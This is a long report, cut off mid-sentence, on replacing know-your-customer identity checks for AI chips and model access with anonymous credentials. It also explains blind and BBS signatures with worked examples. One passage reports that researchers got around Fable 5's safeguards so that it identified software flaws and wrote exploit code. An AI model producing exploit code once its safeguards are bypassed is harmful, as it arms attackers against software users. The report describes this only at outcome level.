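# Anonymous credentials and privacy-preserving customer checks for AI compute and model access

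## What customer checks ask, and what an anonymous credential changes

An anonymous credential is a signed digital statement about a person or an organisation, for instance that it holds a certain licence. The holder can prove the statement without revealing which holder it is. Cryptographers have worked on such credentials since the 1980s, mostly for use with shops, banks and public offices. Using them with companies that rent out AI chips or sell access to AI models is a newer idea. Governments increasingly want these companies to know who their customers are, which usually means collecting names and documents. Whether a credential could replace that process depends on what customer checks involve, and banks have spent the longest defining them.

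### Know-your-customer checks in banking

A know-your-customer (KYC) check is how a provider establishes who a customer is, whether it may serve them, and what risk they pose. American banks adopted these checks gradually over three decades. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required them to keep records and led to reports on cash transactions above $10,000. From April 1996 they also had to report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more. *Banking's Proposed "Know Your Customer" Rules* (Murphy, 2001) describes how regulators proposed formal know-your-customer programmes in December 1998 and withdrew the proposal in March 1999, after one agency alone had received 254,394 comments, most of them strongly opposed. Small banks objected to the cost, and individuals and businesses feared for their privacy. The USA PATRIOT Act became law in October 2001, after the September attacks, and banks have since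 had to run customer identification programmes.

The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force, a body that the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. FATF (2012) sets out the current recommendations, last amended in June 2026, which countries turn into national law. The tenth covers customer checks and, in the text published by the task force's Caribbean counterpart, CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, begins by banning anonymous accounts. A bank must identify the customer and verify the identity from independent documents or data. It must also find the beneficial owner, meaning the human being who ultimately owns or controls a corporate customer, and understand what the account is for. It must then monitor the account for transactions that do not fit what it knows about the customer. A bank that cannot do these things must refuse the customer or end the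 relationship.

These duties combine four questions: who the customer is, whether a sanctions list or a missing licence makes them ineligible, what they do with the service, and whom the authorities can hold responsible if something goes wrong later. Banks seldom need to separate these questions, because a verified name helps answer all of them. A clerk can check the name against a list, file transactions under it and give it to the police. An anonymous credential separates the questions because it can show that a customer is eligible without revealing their name.

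### Why the same checks are wanted for chips and models

The case for checking people who rent AI chips began with a gap in export law. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but in 2023 a Chinese company could still use those chips through American cloud companies, which had no duty to verify their customers' identities. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, argued against closing the gap with a blanket ban, because a cloud company can meter a rented chip and switch off access at any time, while nobody can recall a chip that has left the country. They proposed that cloud companies run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on any customer whose total computation passes a threshold, initially set near the amount used to train GPT-4. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*,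 argued more broadly that companies renting out computing power should have legal obligations for the AI their customers build and run.

A check on chips misses a good deal. Egan and Heim conceded that some smaller models, which don't need much computing power, already raised concerns about biochemical weapons. And a person who wants dangerous help from an existing model needs only an account. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, therefore describes two kinds of customer check, one by cloud companies on AI developers and one by AI companies on their users. Some AI companies now check users of their more sensitive services.

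The two settings differ most in how many customers must be checked. Egan and Heim expected their threshold to catch only a handful of models at the time, made by organisations that could afford to comply. (They cite an estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4.) The documents they had in mind are corporate records, such as proof of incorporation, a tax number and a list of directors, along with the owners' home addresses and birth dates. Model access is a mass market. Eastmoney's *ChatGPT付费用户突破1亿 OpenAI新智能体Dots扩大服务范围* (2026) reported OpenAI's announcement in December 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers. A check that costs little compared with a contract for thousands of chips may be far too expensive to run on each of a billion users, and the file it creates describes a private person.

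Restricted models, which a company offers only to customers with a recognised need, fall between these extremes. Suppose a university laboratory that studies dangerous viruses wants to use one. The company serves only laboratories that a national biosafety authority has vetted, because answers that help design a vaccine could also help build a weapon. Under an ordinary KYC check, the laboratory submits its registration, the names of its director and staff, and perhaps copies of their passports. The company then records each question the laboratory asks the model under the laboratory's name.

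### Names beside usage histories

The model's maker now knows which virus the laboratory is working on, and how the work is going, months before the laboratory publishes anything. It could profile the laboratory, offer better terms to a competitor, or cut the laboratory off when its research becomes inconvenient. Providers have more reason to misuse what they know when they compete with their customers, and several of the largest cloud companies build their own AI models while renting chips to other developers. A government that can demand the records can see what the whole field is doing from a few companies' files.

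A cloud company already knows how much computing power each customer uses, so Egan and Heim thought that their scheme required no sacrifice of privacy. But the scheme adds verified owners to that record, and reports to the government on customers who match a "high-risk" profile. Egan and Heim also suggest that cloud companies pool information, in a way that preserves privacy, to catch customers who split their purchases among several providers. Joining records makes billing data more sensitive. Palakodety (2025), in *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers*, calls an identifier that people use everywhere a "join key" because anyone who obtains two databases can use it to match their records. According to the paper, a breach at one large institution can release millions of entries ready for matching.

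Older record systems suggest what could happen to named usage records. According to Murphy, the Supreme Court found in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that customers have no constitutional expectation of privacy in the records their bank keeps on them. Two years later, Congress passed a statute in response that regulates federal access but exempts records banks are already required to report. In *Scientific American*, the cryptographer Chaum mentioned murderers who found their victims through government address records, and an attempt by the IRS to select people for audits using income estimates from mailing-list companies. None of these examples involves an AI company. They make it plausible that a large store of named usage records would be misused, but they don't show how often a provider would use such records against a customer or a rival.

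### Chaum's proposal

In *Security without Identification*, Chaum (1985) warned of a "dossier society" in which computers would infer people's habits, whereabouts and associations from everyday purchases. He also acknowledged that people forge certificates, copy them and lend them to friends, and that organisations naturally respond with linked databases and national identity cards. To give organisations security without linking people's records, he proposed breaking the connection between obtaining a credential and using it.

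The arrangement has three roles. The *issuer* (the biosafety authority in the example) vets the customer and signs the credential. The *holder* (the laboratory) keeps the credential and proves things with it. The *provider* (the model's maker) checks the proof and decides whether to serve the customer. Each use of the credential to convince a provider is called a *showing*.

Chaum used a paper analogy to explain the mathematics behind anonymous credentials. A person invents a different pseudonym for each organisation and writes them all on one slip. The slip goes into an envelope lined with carbon paper, with a window that shows only the pseudonym meant for the issuer. The issuer signs across the whole outside of the envelope in a pattern that represents the kind of credential it grants, and the carbon paper copies the pattern onto the whole slip. The person then moves the slip to a new envelope,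 whose window shows a different pseudonym and the part of the pattern beside it. The provider can recognise the issuer's signature but cannot see the pseudonym that the issuer saw.

A nightclub wristband is a more familiar comparison. The doorman checks a guest's identity card and gives them a plain wristband. The barman sees the wristband and serves the drink without learning the guest's name. If all the wristbands look alike, the doorman and barman cannot work out who drank what, even if they later share what they saw.

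### What a good credential has to guarantee

*Unforgeability* means that nobody can make a valid credential without the issuer's help. In Chaum's design, this depended on codes that an attacker could break only with an impractically large number of guesses.

*Unlinkability* means that nobody can link a showing of the credential to its issuing, or to another showing, even if the issuer and provider cooperate. Chaum's design made the first kind of link impossible, however much computing power the organisations had. It allowed some links of the second kind, since a customer with a continuing relationship, such as a bank account, could keep using one pseudonym there. Palakodety lists the two as separate properties, and the choice between them matters for AI. If a laboratory keeps one pseudonym with the model's maker, the maker sees a long history under that pseudonym. This helps the maker notice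 a suspicious series of questions, but a long enough history may also reveal the laboratory's identity. If every showing is unlinkable, the maker sees only separate requests that it cannot connect.

*Selective disclosure* means revealing or proving only what the provider needs. The authority's credential may contain several *attributes*: the laboratory's name, country and safety level, and the credential's expiry date. The laboratory could prove that its safety level is high enough and that the credential is still valid, without revealing anything else. Chaum already described how a person might use a statement of exact income to prove only that the income lies within a range. More recently, *Personhood credentials*, by Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, proposes letting people prove to websites only that they are human, arguing that strict identity checks undermine anonymity online.

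How much protection a credential gives depends on the *anonymity set*, all the customers who could have produced a given showing. If the authority has vetted four hundred laboratories, the model's maker knows that one of the four hundred is asking. If the maker also demands proof of the country and the type of virus studied, perhaps three laboratories remain. For the largest chip rentals, the set may be tiny from the start, since few organisations in the world could place the order. A credential can still keep the owners' home addresses out of a cloud company's files, but it will hardly conceal which company is training a giant model, so anonymity has more to offer users of models than customers renting chips on that scale.

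An anonymous credential lets a provider settle one of the four questions in a KYC check, whether the customer is eligible. The issuer must still inspect the customer's papers to establish identity. If a shell company fools the issuer, every provider that trusts the credential will make the same mistake and would have difficulty discovering it. The model's maker can still see part of what the laboratory does with the model, because it can read each question and refuse it, but it may no longer be able to tell which questions come from the same customer. Banks have a similar problem with customers who split a large deposit into several small ones to stay under the $10,000 limit, and Egan and Heim expect AI developers to split up their computing projects in the same way. To catch them, a cloud company has to recognise that several purchases come from one customer, which unlinkability prevents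 unless the credential has some form of counting built in.

Responsibility after the fact is the hardest of the four to reconcile with anonymity, but Chaum meant to preserve it. He imagined clearing houses that would regularly issue "no serious abuse" credentials, so that a person who had cheated one organisation would lack the credential that others wanted to see.

### Why one shared pass will not do

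Giving all four hundred laboratories the same secret code would save the authority much of this trouble, but a single theft would compromise the whole scheme. Every showing would look identical, which would make the anonymity set as large as possible but would also prevent the model's maker from telling laboratories from impostors. A digital code is much easier to copy than a plastic wristband, and a thief who stole it from one careless laboratory could pass it to any number of strangers. The maker could stop them only by cancelling the code, which would shut out every laboratory as well.

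Separate credentials do not solve this by themselves. With an ordinary account, a provider can notice when one user logs in from two continents within an hour. With anonymous credentials, it cannot link the two logins, so a credential that has been stolen, or that a dishonest laboratory rents out, can go unnoticed. Designers can limit each credential to a single use or a fixed number of uses, as Chaum did for digital money by having the bank keep a list of the note numbers it had already accepted. They can also let a provider refuse a particular credential without learning whose it is, or lock the credential's secret inside a chip in the holder's device. With the chip, the system's security depends on the least secure device it allows.

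### The evidence available

Several kinds of evidence help show whether such a credential could replace a KYC check. The checks that AI companies already run indicate which of the four questions matter to them. Mathematical constructions come with proofs of what is possible under stated assumptions, for example that forging a credential is as hard as some problem nobody knows how to solve, but these proofs don't protect against a careless issuer. Deployed systems provide real figures for speed and cost, often from uses where letting in the wrong person does little harm. Prototypes built for AI services show that the parts fit together, but not that a company would depend on them. Experiments on linking measure how much anonymity remains once a provider can read what its customers write. Legal texts determine whether a provider may accept a proof of eligibility at all, and even a flawless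 one is of little use to a cloud company whose regulator requires a name and address on file.

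## The checks AI companies use now, and the order of June 2026

AI companies check only some of their customers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ask certain users for identity documents. OpenAI also investigates customers more closely before it relaxes its models' limits on hacking or sensitive biology. Both companies link the results of these checks to the customer's account. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, but the company could not tell which of its customers were foreign nationals.

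### Documents and selfies

Anthropic asks for documents when a customer wants certain capabilities, and sometimes during routine account checks. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a phone with a camera and a physical passport, driver's licence or national identity card, and may also require a live selfie. An outside firm, Persona Identities, collects and stores the pictures. Anthropic decides how Persona may use them and how long it keeps them. Anthropic promises not to train models on the data, and to give it to outsiders only when legally required. In June 2026 Anthropic described the check only for individuals. By November it was also verifying organisations, which must supply a legal name, an address, a registration number and the photo ID of the person applying.

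Splitting the work between Persona and Anthropic protects the customer much less than separating an issuer from a provider, though the two arrangements are a little alike. Anthropic doesn't copy the images to its own systems, but its staff can view them through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. The customer then uses Claude through the same account that Persona checked, so only promises and contracts keep the customer's name separate from their conversations.

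OpenAI began verifying organisations in April 2025. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that developers could unlock advanced models by supplying a government ID. OpenAI now has one check for businesses and another for individuals, which it uses separately or together. According to its *API Organization Verification*, a business provides its legal name, its address, a tax or registration number if requested, and accurate information about what it does or intends to do with OpenAI's services. OpenAI may compare the answers with official registers and screen the business for risk. An individual provides a physical ID with a name, birth date and portrait, and possibly a selfie. Ordinary users may get a similar request, and OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company makes no exceptions.

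OpenAI allows a person to verify only one account or organisation. This makes it harder to open many accounts, or to come back under a new one after a ban. To enforce the rule, OpenAI or a contractor has to keep a record of whose documents it has already seen. If an anonymous credential hid the customer's name, the company would need another way to recognise a second application from the same person.

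Both companies refuse digital documents. Anthropic did not accept mobile driver's licences in June 2026 and still didn't in November, and OpenAI's instructions from October exclude both mobile licences and digital ID cards. These are the documents best suited to selective disclosure. A mobile driver's licence is a signed file on the holder's phone, which the holder can use to prove, for example, that they are over 18 without revealing their address, while a photograph of a plastic card reveals everything printed on it. Neither company gives a reason in its instructions. They may be worried about forgeries, since a picture of a phone screen proves little unless the checker also verifies the file's signature.

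Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure have traditionally asked for less, opening ordinary accounts for people who supply contact details and a payment card. This information helps with billing and fraud prevention but doesn't establish who owns a company or which country's passport its director holds. These cloud providers also sell access to the AI companies' models. A check that an AI company runs on its own website therefore won't cover customers who buy access through a cloud provider, unless the two companies share the results.

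### Vetted access for cybersecurity and biology

Security researchers and criminals often ask a model for the same thing, such as code that exploits a flaw in a program. OpenAI therefore makes its ordinary models cautious and vets people who want fewer refusals. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) indicates how much depends on the vetting. On the company's own set of advanced hacking requests, its general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work, completed 95.0%.

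The programme, called Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends for most defenders, reduces refusals on some general models, and both individuals and organisations can apply. Daybreak Red adds the specially trained models and, as of November 2026, is available only to organisations, with a few exceptions for individuals. The newest of these models, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval and works only from listed network addresses. Applicants may have to describe their security work, their capabilities and the workspace they will use. OpenAI weighs these answers alongside the identity check, and considers whether the applicant would strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. No government register contains that kind of information, so a credential from an outside issuer could supply at most part of the application.

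Individuals must be at least 18 and hold a paid plan. Persona checks them too. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a government ID check, know-your-customer checks and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. OpenAI also requires individuals to log in with a physical security key, a small device that stores a secret nobody can copy. It first gave existing users until 1 September 2026, then extended the deadline to 1 October. When a user registers a key, OpenAI verifies signed information about the key's model, and it currently rejects two models from one manufacturer.

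The keys make it harder to steal or rent out credentials. A thief who learns a researcher's password still can't log in, and a researcher who wanted to sell access would have to send the buyer the physical key. Anonymous credentials locked to a device would need the same upkeep as OpenAI's list of rejected key models, because someone has to keep deciding which devices to trust.

After finding a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue users and told them to apply again. It could do this easily because each approval was tied to a known account. An issuer that found a similar fault after issuing anonymous credentials would need a way to cancel them even though providers could not tell whose they were.

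For biology, OpenAI vets organisations. A virus laboratory that filled in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* in June 2026 had to supply a verifiable identity, the applicant's affiliation and authority to apply, and a research purpose that fitted the institution's mission. It also had to agree to report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours, to name a person responsible for watching for insider threats, and to cover OpenAI's liabilities if it used the access in breach of the contract and that use harmed a third party. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences, has its own application. OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September, according to *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate academic plan through which laboratories at American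 universities can apply.

A biosafety authority could sign several of the facts on the biology form: that the laboratory exists, that it works on viruses for a legitimate purpose and that it has controls against insiders. The contract is harder to replace, because OpenAI wants a party it can call when something looks wrong and sue if somebody gets hurt. An anonymous customer can't offer that unless the issuer agrees to stand in for the customer.

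These programmes also show that AI companies care about all four questions in a KYC check. Besides verifying identity, OpenAI controls Daybreak through account security, monitoring, limits on approved use and legal attestations. Customers may not resell their access or build it into products for others. A company that kept no record of customers' names would still want to know whether they were breaking these rules, and it could detect most breaches only once they were using the model.

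### What happens to stored documents

Copies of identity documents are valuable to thieves, and companies that collected them for online checks have had them stolen. In July 2025 Tea, an app on which women warn each other about men they have dated, disclosed that intruders had obtained about 72,000 images, including about 13,000 selfies and photographs of identity documents that users had submitted to verify their accounts. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that an attacker might have obtained photographs of the government IDs of about 70,000 users, who had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age. A contractor was handling the appeals.

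The two incidents show that one breach can expose tens of thousands of people and that hiring an outside firm doesn't remove the danger. But neither company sells AI, and two incidents are too few to establish how often such leaks happen. Discord chose Persona for age checks in early 2026 and then backed out after users objected, according to the Miami Herald. The newspaper also reported that Anthropic's spokesperson would not say when Persona deletes the documents it holds for Claude. Roblox, a gaming platform that also uses Persona, says it deletes users' images immediately after processing them.

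Collecting face data makes the problem worse, because a person can replace a stolen passport but not a face. Anthropic's privacy policy has explicitly covered identity checks since 8 July 2026. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* reports that the data may include an image of the identity document, its number, and the customer's birth date and picture. The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* also lists templates of facial geometry, the measurements that software uses to recognise a face. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the change applies only to consumer accounts, not to business plans or the developer platform.

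Some users linked this policy to the government's order about foreign nationals. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* found that the plans were much older than the order. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that it would flag users who seemed to be under 18, named Persona as its partner in April, and published the new policy on 8 June, four days before the order.

With anonymous credentials, dozens of providers could rely on one issuer's inspection of a customer's passport instead of each collecting another scan and selfie. Fewer companies would then hold documents that thieves could steal. But the issuer may still keep a copy of each passport it inspects, and its files might become a more attractive target, since one break-in could expose the customers of every provider that trusted it.

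### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could do the same in Anthropic's own tests. The administration took the matter far more seriously, and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, spoke of a "cyber weapon".

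At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Lutnick ordered the company not to give foreign nationals access to either model, anywhere in the world, without a licence from his department, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees, and the company's foreign employees elsewhere. Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access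 to an AI model, and thought the legal basis plausible but uncertain.

Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected to the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

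The identity checks that Anthropic already ran were of little use here. It had checked only some of its users, and many of those could have shown a driver's licence. In most American states a licence doesn't record citizenship, and foreigners living there on a visa can get one, as Gizmodo pointed out. Anthropic might know that a business customer was American without knowing which of the customer's employees were. Other companies build products on Anthropic's models, and their users may never have dealt with Anthropic.

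If Anthropic's customers had already held anonymous credentials with nationality among the signed attributes, the company could have asked each customer for a proof of American nationality and kept the models running for those who supplied one, without collecting passports. Whether the Commerce Department would have accepted such a proof is a separate, legal question. Passport scans collected in advance would have worked just as well that evening. The shutdown therefore shows the harm of having no nationality check ready, but it is not by itself a reason to prefer an anonymous check to a named one. The argument for anonymity has to rest on something else, such as the danger of keeping passport scans for hundreds of millions of people in case the government one day asks about them.

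The government eased the order in stages. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, to use Mythos 5. The permission also covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Everyone else remained barred from using Mythos 5, and Fable 5 remained unavailable.

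Within two weeks, access to Mythos 5 had come to depend on a user's employer instead of their nationality. Such a change is awkward for any credential, because a customer can prove only facts that an issuer has already signed. A nationality credential would not have helped a German engineer at a listed company, who was now allowed in, or an American at an unlisted one, who was not. The engineer would have needed a credential from the employer, and Anthropic would have needed an up-to-date copy of the government's list to check it against.

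The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users around the world on 1 July, though Anthropic still offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations. To reach the settlement, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government early access to future models, quicker warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. None of the commitments Anthropic listed involved checking customers' nationality.

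It is hard to say how the two weeks would have gone if Anthropic had been able to check its customers' nationality. A check would not have settled the two sides' dispute over whether the safeguards worked. Anthropic may also have had its own reasons for a complete shutdown. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observed that withdrawing the models from everyone might also have served a political purpose. A nationality check alone would have restored the models only to Americans, and customers abroad would still have had to wait until 1 July.

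## How a credential is signed and shown without a name

A digital signature is a number that only the owner of a secret key can compute and anyone can check with the matching public key. If the biosafety authority signed a laboratory's licence in the ordinary way, any provider could confirm that the licence was genuine. The signature would also identify the laboratory, because each licence has a different signature and the authority knows which laboratory received it. Cryptographers prevent this by having the issuer sign something it cannot see, or by letting the holder keep the signature secret and prove only that it has one. Each approach depends on some calculation being too hard for a forger.

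### Blind signatures

In Chaum's paper analogy, the issuer signs a slip through an envelope lined with carbon paper. A blind signature does the same with numbers, usually using RSA, a signature system from the 1970s. The issuer multiplies two large secret primes and publishes their product n, together with an exponent e. Because it knows the primes, it can also compute a secret exponent d that reverses e. If someone raises a number to the power e, the issuer can recover the number by raising the result to the power d. All of these calculations are done modulo n, which means keeping only the remainder after division by n. An ordinary RSA signature on a message m is m^d, and anyone can check it by raising it to the power e and comparing the result with m.

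Denis, Jacobs and Wood (2023), in *RSA Blind Signatures*, specify the blind version, which has four steps:

1. Blind: the holder picks a random number r and sends the issuer m · r^e.
2. Sign: the issuer raises this to the power d and returns the result, which equals m^d · r because d reverses e.
3. Unblind: the holder divides by r, which leaves the signature s = m^d.
4. Verify: a provider that receives m and s checks that s^e = m.

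Suppose that n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, and that the holder wants a signature on the message 5. The holder picks r = 2, computes 5 × 2³ = 40, and sends the issuer the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 7. The issuer computes 7⁷ modulo 33 and returns 28. Dividing by 2 modulo 33 is the same as multiplying by 17, because 2 × 17 = 34 leaves a remainder of 1. The holder therefore computes 28 × 17 = 476, which leaves the signature, 14. A provider can later check the signature by confirming that 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5, the message.

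The issuer saw only 7 and 28. If it later learns that somebody showed 5 and 14, it cannot connect the two pairs, because another message could have produced the same request. For example, a holder with message 10 and blinding factor 16 would also have sent 7. More computing power would not help the issuer, since the numbers it saw fit every possible message equally well.

In real systems n has more than 600 digits, and the holder hashes and pads the message before blinding it. Without hashing and padding, anyone could forge a signature by working backwards, for example by choosing 2 as the signature, cubing it, and presenting 8 as the message. Denis and colleagues cite a proof by Anna Lysyanskaya that someone who has obtained ten signatures, for example, cannot produce an eleventh. The proof assumes that a problem called one-more-RSA is hard and that the hash function is perfectly random,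 which no real hash function is.

When blind signatures serve as credentials, the signed message is a long random serial number. The holder shows the credential by sending the number and its signature, and the provider records the number so that it can refuse any reuse. Each signature can be shown only once, because the provider would recognise the same pair if it appeared again. A laboratory that wants a thousand unlinkable sessions with a model therefore needs a thousand signatures.

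Persona, which inspects identity documents for Anthropic and OpenAI, already issues blind signatures for a service called Relay. According to Persona's *Blind RSA*, the company knows which platform requests a signature, but the blinding prevents it from recognising the token when someone later redeems it.

An issuer that signs a message without seeing it cannot vouch for its contents, so the signature proves only that the issuer approved somebody. The authority could use one key for laboratories at safety level three and another for level four, but adding countries and expiry dates would soon require hundreds of keys. A *partially blind signature* avoids this. The holder and the issuer agree on a public part of the message, such as the expiry month, and the rest stays hidden. One RSA version gives each public part its own exponent, so a signature made for June fails the check for July. NCC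 Group (2023), a security firm that reviewed this design, describes its underlying assumption that an attacker who can choose among several exponents still cannot compute the required root for any of them. The provider sees the public part each time the holder shows the credential, so the holder stays anonymous only if many other customers share the same public part.

RSA is still used here partly because the alternatives have drawbacks. Most newer cryptography uses elliptic curves, which allow much shorter keys. However, in *Practical Blind Signatures in Pairing-Free Groups*, Klooß, Reichle and Wagner found that existing blind signatures on ordinary curves were either inefficient or needed stronger assumptions.

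### Signatures designed for proofs

*An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation* (Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, 2001) presented the first practical credential that a holder could show any number of times without returning to the issuer and without the showings being linkable to each other. The holder uses a zero-knowledge proof to convince the provider that it has a signature from the issuer, without ever revealing the signature.

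Such proofs could already handle any signature in principle. In *A Signature Scheme with Efficient Protocols*, Camenisch and Lysyanskaya explained why this was impractical at the time: the holder would have to break the signature check down into a circuit of simple logical operations and prove that the whole circuit gave the right answer. They designed a signature with a simpler equation, which a holder could prove directly. To sign the attributes m₁ to m_L, the issuer picks a random prime e and a random number s, and uses its secret primes to find a number v such that

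v^e = a₁^m₁ · a₂^m₂ · … · a_L^m_L · b^s · c (modulo n).

The letters a, b and c stand for numbers in the issuer's public key. Each attribute is the exponent of its own number, so the holder can prove something about one attribute while hiding the others. The security proof relies on the *strong RSA assumption* that, given n and a number u, nobody can find any v and any exponent e above 1 such that v^e = u. This is slightly stronger than the ordinary RSA assumption because the attacker may choose the exponent instead of having it fixed in advance.

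Newer designs mostly use elliptic curves. A curve supplies points that anyone can add together or multiply by a whole number. Computing x · G from a number x and a point G is easy, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover x from the two points. This is the *discrete logarithm problem*. It makes possible a short proof that a holder knows the x behind a public point X = x · G:

1. The holder picks a random number k and sends T = k · G.
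2. The provider replies with a random challenge c.
3. The holder answers with z = k + c · x.
4. The provider checks that z · G = T + c · X.

A holder that can answer two different challenges for the same T must know x, because it could work out x from the difference between the two answers. The provider learns nothing about x, because it could have produced an equally convincing record without the holder by choosing c and z first and then computing T = z · G − c · X. In practice, the holder computes the challenge itself by hashing T and the rest of the showing, so it needs to send only one message. *Interactive Sigma Proofs* (Orrù and Yun, 2026) is a draft specification for proofs of this type.

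*BBS signatures*, named after the cryptographers Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, combine such proofs with a short signature. Looker, Kalos and colleagues (2026), in *The BBS Signature Scheme*, a draft specification, give this signing equation:

B = P + t · Q + m₁ · H₁ + … + m_L · H_L

A = B / (x + e)

P, Q and the Hs are fixed public points, with one H for each attribute. The issuer's secret key is x. The hash t ties the signature to the issuer's public key and a short header. The issuer computes a random-looking number e for each signature. The signature consists of A and e.

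Sending A to a provider would identify the holder, so the holder disguises it. For each showing it picks two new random numbers, r₁ and r₂, and computes three points:

Ā = r₁ · r₂ · A

D = r₂ · B

B̄ = r₁ · D − e · Ā

If the signature is genuine, the random numbers cancel and B̄ equals x · Ā. The provider does not know x, but it can check this with a *pairing*, a function on certain curves that lets it test whether B̄ is the same multiple of Ā as the issuer's public key is of its base point.

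This example uses whole numbers modulo 11 in place of the points, which would offer no security. Let x = 3, e = 4 and B = 5. Then A = 7, because 7 × (3 + 4) = 49, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 11. With r₁ = 2 and r₂ = 3, the holder sends Ā = 9, D = 4 and B̄ = 5. These pass the check that x × Ā equals B̄, because 3 × 9 = 27 also leaves 5. With r₁ = 5 and r₂ = 2, the same credential gives 4, 10 and 1, which also pass. A different credential, with A = 3, e = 1 and B = 1, would give the first three numbers with r₁ = 9 and r₂ = 4, so the credential cannot be identified from these numbers.

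The holder must still prove that it built the three points correctly and that the attributes it reveals are ones the issuer signed. It does both by proving that it knows the secret multipliers on the right-hand side of two equations:

B̄ = r₁ · D − e · Ā

P + t · Q + revealed attributes = (1/r₂) · D − hidden attributes

In the second equation, each attribute stands for its number multiplied by its point H. The provider can compute the left-hand side from what it has received. If the holder changed a revealed attribute, it could no longer find multipliers that balance the equation. The holder includes a fresh random value from the provider in the hash, so an eavesdropper who records the showing cannot reuse it.

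In *Revisiting BBS Signatures*, Tessaro and Zhu proved that forging a BBS signature is hard under the *q-strong Diffie–Hellman assumption*. Under this assumption, an attacker who sees a point P multiplied by x, by x² and so on up to x^q still cannot compute P/(x + c) for any number c. The value q is the number of signatures the issuer has made, so the assumption becomes riskier as the issuer signs more credentials. Chairattana-Apirom and Tessaro (2025) examined how much this matters. One attack on the assumption takes about √(p/q) steps, where p is the number of points, roughly 2²⁵⁵ in the draft. By that formula, issuing a million credentials reduces the number of steps by a factor of about a thousand, to around 2¹¹⁷, which is still more than any computer could carry out.

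### Proving a range or an inequality

A credential's exact expiry date might single out one laboratory, so the holder may want to prove only that the date lies in the future. The holder first computes a *commitment* to the date m, the point C = m · G + s · H. The random number s hides m, and the holder cannot later claim that C contains a different date. The holder then proves that C contains the same date as the signed credential. If the credential has 300 days left, the holder writes 300 in binary as 100101100 and commits to each of the nine digits separately. The holder then proves that each digit is 0 or 1 and that together they equal the expiry date minus today's date. If the credential had expired yesterday, the difference would be −1, which in arithmetic modulo p is a number far too large for nine binary digits, so the proof would fail.

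The holder can prove that an attribute differs from some value by proving that the difference between them is not zero. For example, to prove that its country is not on a list of forbidden countries, the laboratory subtracts a forbidden country's code from its own and proves that it knows a number which, multiplied by the difference, gives 1. If the codes were equal, the difference would be zero and no such number would exist. The laboratory repeats the proof for each country on the list.

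The issuer has to plan for these comparisons because BBS software normally hashes each attribute before signing it, and a hashed date cannot be compared with today's date. Looker and colleagues explain how an application can sign dates and ages as plain numbers instead. Bormann (2026) has drafted a credential format in which separate sub-proofs use commitments to hidden attributes. The format can also tie a credential to a key in the holder's device.

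*Blind BBS Signatures* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026) extends the BBS scheme so that the issuer can sign some attributes without seeing them. A laboratory could use this to put its own secret key into the credential. A thief who copied the issuer's files could not then use the credential. Limits on how often a holder may show a credential also often depend on a hidden key of this kind.

### When the issuer and the provider share a key

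Pairings are slow compared with other operations on curves, and they become unnecessary if the provider knows the issuer's secret key. A *keyed-verification credential* replaces the signature with a message authentication code, a value that only someone with the secret key can compute or check. Orrù (2024), in *Revisiting Keyed-Verification Anonymous Credentials*, analyses a design from 2014 in which the credential is a pair of points, U and V. The issuer picks U at random and computes

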